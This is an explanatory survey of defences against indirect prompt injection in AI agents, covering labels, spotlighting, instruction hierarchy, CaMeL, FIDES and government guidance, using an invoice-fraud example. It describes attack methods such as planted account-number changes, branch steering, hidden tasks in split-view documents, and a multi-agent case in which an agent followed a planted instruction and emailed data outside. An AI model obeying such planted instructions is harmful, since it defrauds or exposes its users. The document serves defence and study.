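When a model summarises an invoice together with the company's own purchase order, the summary needs a label too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the standard rule from information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here z is the summary, x and y are the two documents, and ℓ is the label of each. The join, ⊔, combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as both, so an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input. If the only levels are trusted and untrusted, the output is untrusted whenever either input is.

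The same rule protects secrets. If a label lists the people who may read a document, the join of two labels keeps only the names on both lists. Suppose the clerk and the manager may read a contract, and the clerk and the supplier may read an invoice. Only the clerk may read a reply that draws on both, so the software would stop the assistant from emailing it to the supplier.

Costa and colleagues apply the rule strictly to language models. Because it is hard to tell which parts of a model's input affected its answer, they give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. A converter's output should likewise carry the label of its input. A caption is untrusted if the picture came from a stranger, even if the company's own captioner wrote it, and translating an invoice does not make it more trustworthy. Trust can rise only through endorsement, which means that a person deliberately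 chooses to rely on a particular piece of data or a rule explicitly allows it.

### Labels the model is asked to respect

The easiest way to use provenance is to tell the model about it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark a document. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the mark runs throughout the text. Encoding converts the whole document into a code that capable models can read. In each case, the developer explains the mark in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

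Hines and colleagues at Microsoft used 1,000 synthetic documents that each told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised unmarked documents, the attack succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. Encoding the text made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well. Both models are now very old, and the attacks were all of the same simple kind. The researchers warned that an attacker who learned the delimiters could insert them in a document.

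The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, trains a model to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's later order as system, developer, user and tool output, from highest to lowest. They define the model's task as narrowing down a set of acceptable answers, one level at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one answer; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

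Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, and Bᵢ is the set of answers still acceptable after that level is applied. The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one.

This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a fraudulent invoice may not create one. When the clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice that lists a new account number, the assistant can follow both the clerk and the invoice, so the ranking alone gives it no reason to reject the number.

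Training can still make models considerably more resistant. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions while another model kept inventing new attacks. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so it still failed nearly 12% of the time. Its general chat answers also compared slightly less well with an older model's than they had before training.

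In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested how reliably 32 model configurations follow the higher-ranked instruction when instructions conflict. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of conflicts between the system and the user, but in only 69.6% of conflicts between the user and a tool's output. Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the facts or language of an answer, so an assistant that refuses to make an unrequested payment may still misreport what an invoice says.

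Some researchers have tried to represent instructions and data differently in the model's input. StruQ trains a model on prompts with separate sections for each, and instructional segment embeddings add a signal to every token showing which section it belongs to. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues defeated a combination of StruQ and the instruction hierarchy with a 100% attack success rate. None of these methods stops untrusted text from influencing what the model does.

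### Keeping the planner away from the document

In 2023, Willison proposed a dual-model pattern, in which a privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents. If a user wants three emails summarised and sent to a colleague, the privileged model can plan every step without reading the emails. An instruction in one of them might corrupt the summary, but it could not add a step to the plan.

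An attacker can still supply bad data for a step that the user did request, such as a false address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to deal with this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, before any model reads untrusted text.
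2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter sends the document to the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies these labels to anything computed from the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code checks the labels of the values in the call, then allows or denies it.

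Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible because its planner chooses one step at a time. If a tool returns data that is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The planner can have a quarantined model examine the variable or read the contents directly. Reading them directly makes the planner's whole context untrusted, and from then on FIDES blocks consequential actions such as payments. A separate policy stops the agent from sending data to anyone who is not allowed to read it.

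FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. This lets the planner respond to a document without reading it. For example, the planner can have the quarantined model check whether an email requests a meeting, and create a calendar entry only if the answer is yes. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but cannot use it to pass instructions to the planner because the possible answers are fixed.

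### How well these systems performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark that researchers later used to test Pictionary. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of successful injections in separate runs with attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
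| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack, but they also kept the basic agent from finishing most of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss, completing 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent under policies. With o1, a stronger model, the advantage was 16 points.

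The zeros exclude three attacks on FIDES with policies. AgentDojo's own scoring counted these attacks as successful, but the researchers left them out because they had not really succeeded or had done only what the policies allowed. The researchers had also labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack used. The results therefore show that the software enforces labels when they are correct, but not whether developers would label their own data correctly.

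Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. "Comparable" seems generous, since Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL and similar defences have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attack attempts on each model. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks worked on every leading model tested in a large red-teaming study.

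On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The drop seems to be shrinking as models get better at writing a plan in advance, but it is still substantial. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these tests show how well it protects the plan, not whether it would stop a false account number.

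### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose a supplier's next invoice is a scan that lists a new account for payment. The clerk tells the assistant, which runs on a system like CaMeL, to pay it.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The mail system stores the scan | Untrusted, from outside the company |
| Planning | The privileged model writes a plan from the clerk's request | Trusted |
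| OCR | Software transcribes the page, including the request to use a new account | Untrusted, with OCR added to the conversion steps |
| Extraction | The quarantined model finds the amount and the account number | Both values untrusted |
| Payment call | The interpreter puts both values into a request to the payment tool | A trusted plan with untrusted values |

One of the policies in *CaMeLoT* fits this case exactly:

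AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. The policy prohibits any plan that could send money when the recipient or amount is tainted. Nikolaou and colleagues' software checks the plan before it runs, so it would reject this plan before any tool opened the invoice.

It would also reject a legitimate invoice, because that invoice's amount comes from a scan too. A more practical plan would take the account number from the company's own trusted supplier records and have the clerk confirm the amount. The request for a new account would then have no effect on the payment. The quarantined model could still output a yes or no for whether the invoice contains a request to change the account, and the software could send every yes to an employee. If an attacker turned a yes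 into a no, the money would still go to the old account.

A person has to decide whether the supplier has really changed banks, because no policy on labels can distinguish an honest request from a fraudulent one that arrives from the same address with the same label. The employee could phone the supplier on a number already in the records, not one printed on the invoice. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee updates the records, and the new account number becomes trusted by endorsement.

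A policy that checks only where the decision to pay came from would miss this fraud, because the clerk made that decision and the planner can pass on the variable containing the account number without reading it. FIDES can require individual values to be trusted, such as the recipient of a message, but Costa and colleagues' policies for AgentDojo did not check the values in tool calls. A developer who copied those policies for a payment tool would have to add that check.

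### False content in permitted answers

Labels are much better at limiting an assistant's actions than at protecting its answers. If the clerk asks for a summary of an invoice, the assistant has to use the invoice, so a false total in it will appear in the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Their count of successful attacks excludes those that only changed a text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets.

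They reply that a stricter policy could require the data in the answer to be trusted as well. This would protect a report that the company compiles from its own records, but it would also prevent an assistant from summarising a supplier's invoice. For most uses, showing the label with the answer would be more helpful, because the clerk would see that the account number came from an unconfirmed scan.

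False data can also change which part of a plan runs. A CaMeL program might pay an invoice if it is overdue and otherwise wait. The supplier can then trigger the payment by printing an earlier due date, without adding any step to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a failure of the defence, because the plan already contained both outcomes. Companies still have good reason to check the conditions for a payment as carefully as the account number.

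FIDES has a related gap in how it protects secrets. It stops an agent from sending confidential data directly to an outsider, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data from those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outside action once the agent had read anything confidential.

### When everything becomes untrusted

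Because trust never rises by itself, an agent that reads enough outside material may be allowed to do very little. Many AgentDojo banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill, and FIDES blocks these tasks by design. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system on AgentDojo without attacks, each system blocked 17 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

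More precise tracking could reduce such blocking. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both models and ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data influenced the sensitive values in a tool call. But a method that estimates what influenced a model may let a harmful action through if the estimate is wrong.

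Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, argue that label-based systems are usually compared unfairly. A label-based agent that gets no human help is measured against an unprotected agent that may do anything, whereas many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed. With o3-mini, a basic agent needed about 48 over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19.

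Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks. On web tasks that required only posting a comment or voting for a post, it needed no approvals and blocked every attack.

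Prudentia reduces the number of user approvals partly through endorsement. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but the user then vouches for everything in the email that the model will read. With a split-view document, a user who looked only at the rendered page could endorse an eleventh task hidden from view. To prevent this, the approval screen would have to show the converted text, and preferably mark where it differs from the page.

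Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones, instead of testing real users, and they left the design of the approval screens to later research. Their main argument for labels is that fewer approval requests should make careless approval less likely, but the study measured only the number of requests.

### Missing and mistaken labels

A converter that drops or changes a label can defeat the whole scheme. If OCR software returns the text of an unknown supplier's invoice without a label, and the system treats unlabelled text as trusted, it will trust the invoice as much as the company's own data. The policies would still run correctly, but they would be using false information about where the text came from.

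In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists as a limitation that the framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would block more legitimate work at first, but the developer would notice, whereas under the current default a missing label on an OCR tool might go unnoticed until an attack.

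Labels can also be too coarse. Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental labels to the GitHub MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories. The server labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. If a contractor added a picture like the one in the Ghostcommit attack to a private repository, the instructions in it would presumably count as trusted. A label that recorded each file's author would be safer than one based on where the file is stored.

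Text can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a coworker on Slack. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinating agent had it summarised, and neither let the instruction change its plan. The coordinator put the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, followed the planted instruction, and also emailed the data to an outside address.

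All the attacks that got past CaMeL in their main test worked this way. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving agent's planner can read and variables that it cannot. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but task completion on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

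The same design would suit converters. An application could pass a transcript or OCR output only as a labelled variable, never as part of an instruction.

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the tools are trustworthy. Developers can guard against a converter that drops provenance labels by assigning the label outside the converter, based on where the file entered the system. Everything computed from an email attachment would then be untrusted, whatever the OCR software reported. *CaMeLoT* similarly treats a value as tainted if it cannot establish the value's source before the plan runs.

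### Signed content credentials

Content credentials are signed provenance records attached to a picture, video or document, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A credential can include which camera or program produced a file and what edits followed. Anyone can check the signature to see who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

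A valid signature is evidence of origin, but it does not make the content safe to act on. A dishonest supplier can validly sign an invoice that contains a false account number or an instruction to an AI assistant. A missing credential is also weak evidence of a problem, because many legitimate files have none.

The signature covers the original file, not the text that a parser or OCR engine makes from it. An application can use a credential to fill in its own label's source and author, but it still has to carry that label through each conversion and decide separately what the signer may influence. For example, a company might accept a supplier's signed invoice as genuine but not let it change the supplier's bank details.

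### Advice from the UK and US governments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends designing systems on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy comparable to parameterised queries for SQL injection. The article recommends focusing on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

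David C also reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier cannot schedule payments from the company's account, so a model that has read the supplier's invoice should not be able to either. FIDES does something similar when its planner opens an untrusted variable, but a small company could apply the rule without labelling software by giving the assistant that reads invoices no access to the payment system.

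The NCSC accepts that marking data and training models can make attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection and against lists of forbidden phrases. It also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a series of blocked payment requests could reveal an attack before it succeeds. A system that enforces labels would record blocked requests automatically.

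In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused more on measuring the problem. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run initial experiments on evaluating the risk. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. For example, an assistant that only answers questions about invoices would have no payment tool, and one that schedules payments could be limited to accounts already on file.
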